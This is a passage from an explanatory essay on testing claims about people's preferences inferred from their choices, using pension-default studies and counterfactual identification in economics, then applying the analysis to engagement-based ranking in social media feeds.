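Gillingham and colleagues simulated new car taxes for Denmark. Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to "crash testing" a policy before a government adopts it. But a simulation can't show that the preferences in the model are right, because it takes them as given. If Denmark adopted one of the simulated taxes, comparing the results with the forecast would test the preference claim.

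Daniel McFadden's team ran a test of this kind in the 1970s. They estimated how commuters traded off time, cost and other features of their journeys before the BART rail system opened around San Francisco. As McFadden recounts in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2001), they predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, while the official forecast was 15%. The actual figure was 6.2%. McFadden admits they were lucky to be so close, but the trade-offs they had inferred carried over to a form of transport nobody in the data had used.

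### Changes that rival reward functions would survive

A correct prediction supports a reward function only if rival reward functions would have got it wrong. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) worked out when rival reward functions make different predictions. They call a counterfactual prediction identified if every reward function that fits the data implies the same one.

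One of their examples is a simulated firm that decides each year whether to operate in a market. It pays an entry cost when it starts and a fixed cost each year it continues, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Economists can't infer all three amounts from the firm's decisions, so they usually assume one is zero. The table compares the true amounts with two such assumptions, both of which reproduce the firm's original behaviour perfectly. The last two columns give the predicted chance that the firm enters when demand is weak, which is 73.0% without government help.

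| Reward function | Entry cost | Fixed cost | Scrap value | Chance of entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | Chance of entry with a 10% cut in entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True amounts | 9 | 5.5 | 10 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value assumed zero | −0.5 | 6 | 0 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost assumed zero | 113.5 | 0 | 120 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

Ten percent of the true entry cost is 0.9, so the 10% cut and the fixed subsidy actually have the same effect. All three reward functions predict the subsidy's effect correctly. But in the second row the entry cost is negative, so the 10% "cut" acts as a small tax and the predicted effect has the wrong sign. In the third row the cut is worth 11.35, and the predicted gain in the firm's value is 89.8 instead of 5.5.

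Reward shaping explains this pattern. With a discount factor of 0.95, setting h to 10 or −110 for the situation "in the market" turns the true reward function into the second or third one. A fixed subsidy doesn't affect the amounts that shaping adds on entry and takes back later, so they still cancel. A percentage cut in the entry cost changes the amount added on entry but not the amount taken back later, so the two no longer cancel.

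So a tester who offered the fixed subsidy and saw entry rise to 80.3% couldn't tell which row is right. A government that only wants to predict the subsidy's effect doesn't need to know. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that analysts can also safely predict behaviour when a change removes an option without altering what the other options lead to. They generally can't when a change multiplies some rewards by a percentage, gives one group of people another group's rewards, or alters the consequences of actions. Correct assumptions about the form of the rewards can make more predictions safe.

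Predicting whether people will be better off is harder than predicting what they will do. With the fixed subsidy, all three reward functions predict the same gain for the firm and the same behaviour. But suppose every reward in a person's life doubled. All the reward functions in the family would predict the same new behaviour, yet they would give different answers about whether the person was better off. Doubling the rewards makes a good life better and a bad life worse, and people's choices don't show which kind of life they had before.

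Kalouptsidi and colleagues found similar disagreements when they studied American farmland. They estimated farmers' costs of switching between crops and other uses in two ways. One method assumed that leaving a field without crops had no switching cost. The other used fields' resale prices as evidence of what the land was worth to its owners, and the results contradicted that assumption. Both models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but they disagreed about even the direction of the effect of a higher replanting cost, which a fertiliser tax might cause. The resale prices helped because they were evidence from outside the farmers' planting decisions, although using them required assumptions about the land market.

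The analyst's assumption about patience can also be wrong. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, note that most studies simply set the yearly discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99. For one group of farmers in Iowa, they instead assumed that planting decisions pay more when the market is more profitable. Under that assumption, the data were consistent only with discount factors between 0.68 and 0.85, all below the usual range.

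If the remaining reward functions give different predictions, the analyst can report the range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) shows how to calculate bounds on behaviour and average welfare. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (Kline and Tamer, 2024) does something similar for companies that respond to one another, such as airlines deciding which markets to serve. If the range for welfare runs from a large loss to a large gain, the model can't show that a change would give people more of what they want.

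### Choosing a change that reveals more

A tester who wants to find the right reward function, and not just make a safe prediction, should pick changes for which the remaining candidates predict different behavior. Two sufficiently different environments can be enough in principle, but the tester still has to choose them and spend time observing people.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses which environments to observe an expert in. It first observes the expert in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information to what it has already collected. A robotics laboratory, for example, might change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface and ask the expert to move the object again.

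Villin and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from acting on the inferred rewards, across the available environments, shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds. In their experiments, the program needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn rewards that transferred equally well. But the proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert chooses by the softmax formula with a known reliability. If the expert departs from this, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the expert's shortfall. In environments outside the available set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the program sees.

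The method is therefore easier to use in a laboratory than in a kitchen. The pantry's maker could vary the size of the bags, the delivery day and the distance from the sofa to the cupboard, but couldn't list everything the owner cares about. The maker could still test where the candidate reward functions disagree. For example, one might imply that the owner would finish a large bag even if the pantry charged by the handful, while another implies that the owner would stop. Charging by the handful would then be a better test than another month of free access.

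If a prediction holds after such a change, the tester can reject the reward functions that predicted something else. If it fails, the reward function may be wrong, but the tester may also have misjudged the person's patience, mistakes, or beliefs about the change.

### Changing something that should not matter

A tester can look for mistakes by changing a detail that doesn't affect the available outcomes. If people choose differently, their choices can't all reflect a fixed ranking of those outcomes.

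The best-known example is a workplace pension. Until April 1998, employees at a large American health care and insurance company had to sign up for the pension. The company then began to enrol new employees automatically unless they opted out. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that many more employees took part under the new rule. Many also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked.

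In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) reanalysed the company's data and found that 49.1% of employees enrolled when they had to opt in, while 85.9% stayed enrolled when they were enrolled unless they opted out. A behaviour model that took the enrolment rule as an input could predict both figures perfectly. But inferring the value of enrolling with the softmax formula would give −0.04 units under the opt-in rule and 1.81 under the opt-out rule, although the pension was the same.

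Suppose for now that nobody does the opposite of the default under both rules. Then 49.1% of employees enrol under either rule, 14.1% stay out under either rule, and the remaining 36.8% follow the default. The share of employees who want to enrol is then between 49.1%, if none of the default followers want to, and 85.9%, if all of them do. The behaviour model predicts perfectly in both cases, so its accuracy can't narrow this range.

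Goldin and Reck start with the employees whose choice doesn't depend on the default. They make up 49.1 + 14.1 = 63.2% of the total, and 49.1 / 63.2, or 77.7%, of them enrol. To conclude that 77.7% of this group want to enrol, Goldin and Reck need four assumptions:

- the default doesn't change what employees want;
- the employees hired before and after the change are alike;
- employees who would choose the same thing under both rules choose what they want;
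- nobody enrols when they have to opt in but opts out when enrolment is automatic.

The second assumption is necessary because each employee faced only one rule, so nobody can tell whether a particular employee who was enrolled automatically would have signed up on their own. Madrian and Shea supported this assumption by showing that the two groups had similar observable characteristics.

The first assumption is open to doubt because Madrian and Shea thought employees stayed with the default partly out of inertia and partly because they took it as investment advice. If an employee enrols because the company seems to recommend it, the default has changed the employee's beliefs and isn't an irrelevant detail. Goldin and Reck reply that employees who hadn't been automatically enrolled didn't move to the new default contribution rate, though they might have if they had taken it as advice. This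 is reasonable evidence, but those employees may have thought the advice was only for newcomers.

The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both rules. An employee who always puts off saving, and so opts out of automatic enrolment to have more cash now, would count as someone who wants no pension. Goldin and Reck offer some evidence that such mistakes were not the main reason employees stayed out. When they grouped employees by pay, age and sex, the groups that were less keen to enrol also had a larger share of employees leave within two years. Employees who left that early lost the employer's contributions, so those who expected to leave soon had a good reason not to join.

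The fourth assumption excludes contrarians. If everyone who opted out of automatic enrolment were a contrarian who would have signed up under the old rule, only 49.1 − 14.1 = 35.0% of employees would enrol under both rules. Without the fourth assumption, we can conclude only that at least 35% of employees want to enrol.

To estimate what all employees want, we also need an assumption about the followers. Goldin and Reck compare several:

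| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who want to enrol | Share of all employees who want to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They are no keener to enrol than the others | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| They follow it when too little is at stake to justify the effort of choosing | 56% | 69% |
| They want the same as others of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
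| They want the same as the others on average | 78% | 78% |

The last row is the least plausible. The highest-paid employees were about 40 percentage points more likely than the lowest-paid to choose the same thing under both rules. Among employees who did so, the highest-paid were also about 40 points more likely than the lowest-paid to want to enrol. This suggests that followers were less keen on the pension than the others, but doesn't show how much less.

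A further experiment that makes the decision easier could help. In an invented example from Goldin and Reck, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out. Suppose a simpler form changes these figures to 45% and 50%. The proportion who follow the default falls from 25% to 5%, so another 20% of customers now decide for themselves. The proportion who opt in rises by 5 points, so a quarter of that 20% must want to share their data. The calculation assumes that the simpler form changes how people decide but not what they want.

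If changing the default doesn't change people's choices, the default doesn't explain them, but impatience or a false belief still could. If people's choices do change, then the choices of those who follow the default don't reveal what they want, though other people's choices may.

### Correcting a false belief

A preference claim should also predict what someone will do after learning that they were wrong about an option. Suppose the pantry's owner thinks that a brand of vegetable crisps is much healthier than an apple, and takes the crisps on 73% of evenings. In one model, the owner prefers the taste of the crisps by one unit. In a second model, the owner prefers the taste of the apple by one unit but values the supposed health benefits of the crisps at two units. Both models predict 73%. If the owner learns that the crisps are no healthier than the apple, the first model still predicts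 73%, while the second predicts 27%.

The tester has to make sure that the person's belief has changed, and can check this by offering small bets on the facts. It also helps to tell a comparison group something true but irrelevant, in case people change their behaviour just because a researcher has contacted them. The information should be plain, because a vivid description of a crisp factory might put the owner off crisps without correcting any belief about them.

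Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, tested whether information changed how much pension savers contributed. They studied employees over the age of 59½ at seven companies that matched part of what employees paid in. These employees could withdraw their savings at any time without a penalty, so anyone who paid in too little to get the full match was giving up free money. At the average company, 36% of eligible employees in this age group did so. In a survey, the researchers explained to some of these employees what they were losing. Among those who completed the survey, contributions rose by only 0.67% of income, which was not statistically significant.

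A model that treated these employees' contributions as their preferences would imply that they didn't want the extra money. That is hard to believe, since they could have withdrawn it immediately. Ignorance probably wasn't the main reason, because the explanation they were given had so little effect. Most likely, they kept putting off the paperwork, although some may not have trusted or understood the survey.

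If behaviour changes as predicted after the tester corrects a belief, the result supports the model's account of both what the person believed and what they want. If it doesn't change, we can't conclude that the person wants what they keep choosing, because inertia can be strong even when people know the facts, as it was for the employees who gave up their employer's money.

### Comparing the model with considered choices

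None of these tests shows whether a person would stand by a choice after thinking about it. To test a claim about considered preferences, the tester has to compare it with choices people make under good conditions, and has to decide which conditions count as good.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to rank options when a person's choices conflict. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions in which it was made, such as the default or the time of day. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. Their method therefore ranks enrolling above staying out for an employee who would enrol whatever the default, but ranks neither above the other for an employee who follows the default.

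Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst rank more options by setting aside choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation or had impaired judgement. If the pantry's maker had good evidence that an open bag of crisps impairs the owner's judgement, the maker could ignore what the owner does at night and rely on the owner's morning orders. The result depends on which choices the maker ignores. Goldin and Reck also point out that researchers usually see each person choose under only one set of conditions, so they can't tell whose choices conflict.

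In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question whether there is always a preference to find. They criticise economists for treating people as if each had a perfectly rational agent inside, whose preferences would show once somebody removed the effects of psychological error. They discuss a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They then imagine him with all the relevant information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control. His choice might still depend on the display, because he might just feel more like cake when he sees it first. That would involve no mistake about the facts or in his reasoning, so there would be no error to remove.

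This is a strong objection to assuming that there is a stable want behind every inconsistency. It is weaker when we can identify a mistake without first deciding what the person prefers. When Sam mistook wasabi for avocado, for example, we didn't need to posit an inner rational agent to know that he was wrong. An employee who follows the default may be more like the cafeteria customer. If these employees have no settled preference about the pension, then, as Goldin and Reck acknowledge, there is nothing to estimate beyond the 77.7% figure for the others.

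A tester can check whether people have a considered preference by varying how they think about the decision. The pantry's maker could have some owners read about the costs and health effects of snacks, then ask them to plan next month's snacks at different times of day and with the options in different orders. If an owner keeps choosing about two small bags a week, the owner has a stable answer that the model can get right or wrong. If the answers change with the order of the options, the owner may have no considered preference, and the maker should not claim to know it.

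In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a company that had no default and required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its pension plan. This raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with the usual opt-in rule. Many of the employees who didn't sign up under the opt-in rule had evidently not decided against a pension. But having to choose by a deadline doesn't ensure that people think carefully, so even these choices may not be well considered.

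### Offering a commitment

People who know they will be tempted sometimes limit their own future choices, as the pantry's owner did by buying small bags. How they respond to an offer to help them do this can show which of two conflicting wants they side with.

*Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) describes a company that invited employees to commit part of their future pay rises to their pensions. Of those who received the offer, 78% joined. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months, and 80% were still in the plan after four pay rises. Joining is good evidence that many of them wanted to save more than they had been saving. Staying is weaker evidence, because employees remained in the plan unless they opted out.

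Even the decision to accept a commitment can mislead us about what someone wants. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts committing them to go more often and others committing them to go less often. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. They can't have wanted to do both, and some may have misunderstood the contracts or accepted whatever the researchers offered. A pantry that lets its owner lock the crisp drawer should also check whether the owner would accept a lock on the fruit drawer.

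### Asking people what they want

Researchers can also test a preference claim by asking people what they want. People can describe wants they have had no chance to act on, and can say they regret what they did. If a model predicts someone's purchases but contradicts everything they say about their wishes, anyone who treats it as a model of what that person wants needs to explain the difference.

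Statements and actions often differ, however, and we can't assume that the statement is right. *Saving for Retirement on the Path of Least Resistance* (Choi and colleagues, 2006) compares what employees said about their pensions in a survey with their later contributions. Out of every 100 employees, 68 said that they were saving too little, and 24 of these planned to save more within the next two months. Only three of the 24 had done so four months after the survey. Perhaps the other 21 wanted to save more but never got round to it, or perhaps they said what they thought a sensible person ought to say. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, but the high demand for Thaler and Benartzi's plan suggests that such answers are often sincere.

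People can also be wrong about their reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch in no more than about a quarter of cases. When they didn't notice, they often explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes by mentioning features that only that face had. A detailed and confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone knows why they made a choice.

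Stated amounts can be unreliable too. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), people said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 when the question mentioned 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People probably did want to save the birds, but we can't infer from their answers how much more they wanted to save 200,000 than 2,000, which is the kind of comparison a reward function requires.

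A tester can reduce some of these problems by asking about a specific recent event, which leaves less room for guesswork than asking about general wishes. The students who said they wanted a car to drive like them, for instance, gave more useful answers once they had ridden in several cars. The pantry's maker could randomly vary how many crisps the pantry supplies and ask owners at the end of each month whether they would have liked more, fewer, or the same number. If the model is right about what owners want, those who received the amount it recommends should be the least likely to ask for a change.

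## Engagement predictions used as preferences in feeds and recommendations

Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X each have far more content than any user could look at, so they have to choose what to show. They do this mainly by predicting *engagement*, meaning anything a user does with an item, such as clicking on it, liking it, replying to it or watching it to the end. Like the smart pantry, they then supply more of whatever people consume.

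### From a log of clicks to a ranked feed

Most feeds work in roughly the same way.

1. The company records what users do with the items they see.
2. It trains a model on these records to predict how likely a user is to click on, like or reply to a new item, and how long they will watch it.
3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to give the item a score.
4. It shows the items with the highest scores first.
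5. It tells users that these are the items they will value most.

At step 4, the company makes an unstated claim about preferences. Until then, it has only a model of behaviour, which it can check against what users do next. Putting the highest-scoring items first gives users what they want only if they want higher-scoring items more, and the company can't establish that by predicting clicks accurately.

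By step 5, the claim looks like a description of the system. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* explains how Facebook ranks short videos. One possible signal is how closely a video matches what the user tends to interact with, but Meta then says the highest-ranked videos are those predicted to "provide more value for you". In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube states the reasoning explicitly when it says "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch". In the next paragraph, YouTube acknowledges that people do click on videos they don't want to watch when a title misleads them.

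The weights in step 3 also affect which posts rank first. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002, or 0.154, with those weights. A provocative political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01, or 0.29. The political post therefore ranks above the photo, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

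X could not find out whether 27 is the right number by improving its predictions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. According to the paper, companies often look for the weights that maximise *retention*, meaning how many users keep coming back, and they find even that hard to estimate. Retention is also behaviour, so treating it as evidence of what people want requires a separate argument.

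### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues use a 2022 model to show how a company that wants only to please its users can harm them by maximising engagement. In the model, two selves share control of a user who watches one video after another.

The reflective self gets an average value of v from each video while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each video, it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self responds only to the current video. With probability p, the video grips the impulsive self and the user goes straight to the next one. The reflective self can end the visit only after a video that does not grip the impulsive self.

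A visit therefore has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each of these costs the user W. This gives

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, and does so only if it expects a benefit.

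Let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9, so interest lasts for ten videos and brings 5 units of benefit. The site has two kinds of video, which the reflective self values equally. One kind grips the impulsive self 80% of the time and the other 20%. At first the site can't tell them apart and shows equal numbers of each, so p is 0.5. Its engineers then build a better model that correctly predicts which videos will keep the user watching.

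| What the site shows | p | Average videos per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal mix | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Only the more gripping videos | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Only the less gripping videos | 0.2 | 10.25 | 4.75 |

If the site uses the better model to maximise viewing, viewing rises by 27% and the user loses three-quarters of the benefit. The same model could raise the benefit to 4.75, but the site would have to accept shorter visits.

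If the engineers then find videos that grip 90% of the time, the expected benefit falls to −4 and the user stops visiting. Viewing rises from 11 videos to 14 and then drops to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a site can change only how gripping its videos are, the choice that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. In this example, the benefit reaches zero at 15 videos per visit.

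The site can't detect this from the length of visits. If it had instead found videos that kept the reflective self interested for 13 videos rather than ten, with p still at 0.5, the average visit would also have been 14 videos long, but the benefit would have risen to 5.5.

Gripping videos can also be better. If v is 1.3 + 0.4p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 increases viewing from 10 videos to 11 and the benefit from 3 to 4. Raising p to 0.8 increases viewing to 14 but reduces the benefit to 2.2. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the benefit only over the first part of that range.

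These numbers are invented, and the model defines what the user wants as the reflective self's view. It can show that better prediction may make users worse off, but not how often it does. It also assumes that people foresee how long they will stay, which favors the companies because it implies that anyone who keeps coming back is gaining something.

### Quick choices and slower ones on Facebook

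If impulsive behaviour misleads ranking systems, a system trained on quick choices should misjudge people more than one trained on slower choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by measuring how much people and ranking systems favour a user's own group. They used this bias because psychologists find more of it in snap decisions.

The researchers began with a laboratory experiment in which 981 people each picked four films from a list that strangers had apparently recommended. The strangers' names were assigned at random to suggest their race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. People in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for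 people with plenty of time. The researchers then trained one ranking program on each set of choices. The program trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, compared with about one place for the program trained on unhurried choices.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a similar difference between the programs (3.3 places versus 1.9). But the men's own choices showed no significant bias in either condition, so the experiment adds little support for the idea that hurry makes people more biased.

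The researchers then looked at two of Facebook's ranking systems. News Feed ranks posts from friends, which people mostly scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported thinking harder about whom to add than about which posts to interact with.

In the study, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each personal post among the first 60 posts in their News Feed. Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. When 436 of these users went through their first 60 friend suggestions, the researchers found no such gap and could rule out one larger than about 0.2 places. They repeated the study with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a gap of 1.11 places in News Feed and no clear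 gap in friend suggestions.

Data from 104 of the American users suggest where the News Feed gap comes from. Friends of the user's own race wrote 45% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 60% of the last ten the user had liked or commented on. So the ranking fell between what people said they wanted and what they did. Users didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it, which makes it less likely that they hid a preference for their own group.

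The comparison between the two systems is weaker evidence than the News Feed result. Facebook's systems differ in many ways besides how quickly people choose, and the researchers couldn't inspect either. They also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar each suggested friend was, and people know plenty of others they wouldn't want as friends. Finding no gap in friend suggestions therefore doesn't show that Facebook had correctly inferred whom people wanted to add.

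### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed of the latest posts from accounts the user followed. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 American users. The users then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

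Overall, participants rated tweets from the engagement feed 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological feed, a very small difference. They rated the engagement feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The engagement feed also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents.

Cunningham and colleagues report that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than others. People's own ratings show hardly any preference for the engagement feed, but measuring preference by use would suggest a strong one.

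Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user had said about them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Some people apparently want a one-sided feed even when asked directly, which complicates Agan and colleagues' explanation that favouring one's own group is largely a product of quick, automatic behaviour.

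The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study also doesn't establish their considered preferences, because they judged 20 tweets in a row quickly, without informed, unhurried thought. Twitter could have chosen from far more than 20 tweets and might have found civil posts from opponents that users wanted to read.

Epstein and colleagues used a broader measure of what people care about. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts in their feeds. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts. The correlation with the promoted values was more negative for Democrats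 than for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

The kind of engagement seems to matter. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. If people often reply in order to argue, a feed that weights replies heavily would show them more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible, but the data are thin, since only about 65 of the 961 recorded engagements (6.8%) were replies. A mismatch with a person's values also doesn't prove that a post was unwelcome. Some people enjoy an argument, and someone who values tolerance may want to see an intolerant post so that they can answer it.

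### How much of their use people would rather avoid

Ratings of single posts don't show whether people want to spend as much time on social media as they do. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied this question in *Digital Addiction* (2021), using a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults that covered six major platforms.

In one experiment, researchers paid some people to use social media less for a limited time. If past use had no effect on how much people want to use social media, these people should have returned to their old habits when the payments stopped. Instead, they continued to use it less, which suggests that using social media today increases the desire to use it later. The researchers also let people set limits on their own future screen time, and this reduced use substantially. A person who always used their phone exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason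 to set a limit that reduced their use. The results also suggested that people only partly foresee their problems with self-control.

Using an economic model fitted to these results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for about a third of the participants' social media use (summarized in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). By that estimate, a company that counted every minute as wanted would overstate wanted use by half. The figure depends on the economic model, since nobody can observe how the same people would behave with perfect self-control. It also doesn't identify which third of their use people would drop, information a ranking system would need.

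Habit also makes retention a less reliable sign of benefit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so every return visit shows that the user expects to gain something. A real person may open it out of habit, without deciding to. Even in the model, returning doesn't show how much the user expects to gain. The user in the worked example keeps visiting when the benefit falls from 4 to 1.

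### What YouTube and Facebook changed

YouTube has revised its idea of what viewers want several times. In its early days, it promoted whatever had the most views. It then relied on clicks, but learned in 2011 that people who click on a video don't always watch it. In YouTube's example, someone looking for tennis highlights clicks on several videos of fans talking about the match before finding any footage of the match itself. In 2012, YouTube added viewing time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

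YouTube explained in 2021 that viewing time was not enough because people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and regret it. It therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these answers predicts the ratings other viewers would have given. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data and checks the predictions against them.

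This is a real test on new data, but only of how well the model predicts survey answers. In terms of the two-selves model, YouTube's star ratings measure how good the video was, v, but not what the viewer gave up to watch it, W. Someone who should have gone to bed two hours ago can honestly give the video five stars. Facebook has asked people whether a post was "worth your time", which comes closer to v − W. According to Cunningham and colleagues, though, this standard is easy to meet, and the answers hardly separate posts that were somewhat worth people's time from those that were very much worth it.

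Facebook has also used surveys to predict which posts people will find inspiring. In 2021, it stopped using the likelihood that a user would comment on or share a political post as a reason to promote that post, and in 2022 it began asking users whether they wanted to see more or less of particular posts. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer model, which predicts from survey answers whether a video matches a user's "true interests". Meta reports that the model increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

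The new model runs alongside the old ones and adds one more input to the final score, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*. Social Media Today reports that Facebook's recommendations matched users' true interests 48.3% of the time before the surveys and more than 70% afterwards. These two figures may not measure the same thing, and "true interests" means answers to a survey question.

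Most of the industry still uses surveys only to supplement engagement data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* finds that their use in ranking is "far from pervasive" and that many companies still judge their staff by engagement. Companies also rarely run experiments for longer than three months, though a change that people come to appreciate may look like a failure at first. Companies also still describe their data as if people enjoy whatever they watch. In early 2026, YouTube's help page for video makers described a viewer's watch history as "content they've enjoyed".

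### The case for engagement and the trouble with surveys

Engagement is often a reasonable guide to what people value. In the Facebook study, the posts that users said they wanted to see tended to rank higher in News Feed. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more often than people with chronological ones. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a mostly chronological feed for three months in 2020, their time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Habit may explain part of this, but a chronological feed can also be worse because it buries a close friend's news under dozens of dull posts.

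Engagement over a long period may track value better than engagement over a few days. When YouTube demoted trashy, tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above the level of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, judging the change by its early results would have misled the company about what kept people coming back.

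Surveys have serious problems too. Few people see them, and fewer answer. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Some of the rest is probably noise, since the same person might answer differently the next day, but the predictions are still a weak basis for inferring what an individual wants.

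People also answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A low rating on that question may be a good reason to demote a post, but it isn't evidence that a particular user doesn't want to see it.

People may also give answers that make them look good. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like the posts. Perhaps they regret looking, or don't want to admit that they enjoyed it.

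Letting people adjust their own feeds avoids some of this, but few do, and defaults affect the result. An internal Meta document from 2021 reports that 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts on posts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. As with the workplace pension, about a third of people seem to have followed whichever default they had, so their behaviour doesn't show what they want.

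### A mistaken preference claim or a business aim

A company may also rank by engagement without believing that engagement shows what people want. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) describes the usual business model, in which platforms keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues accept that if the goal is to maximise engagement, there is no mental state to infer and so no inversion problem. A good forecast of viewing time is then what the company needs. Critics can object to that goal, but they can object to an inference about preferences only if the company also tells users that it is showing them what they prefer.

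The difference has legal consequences. In March 2026, the decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, which is a different charge from misunderstanding their users. In Lawfare, people who have long worked in and studied large platforms dispute that companies care only about engagement. They argue that a company that wants to last has to think about the health of its platform.

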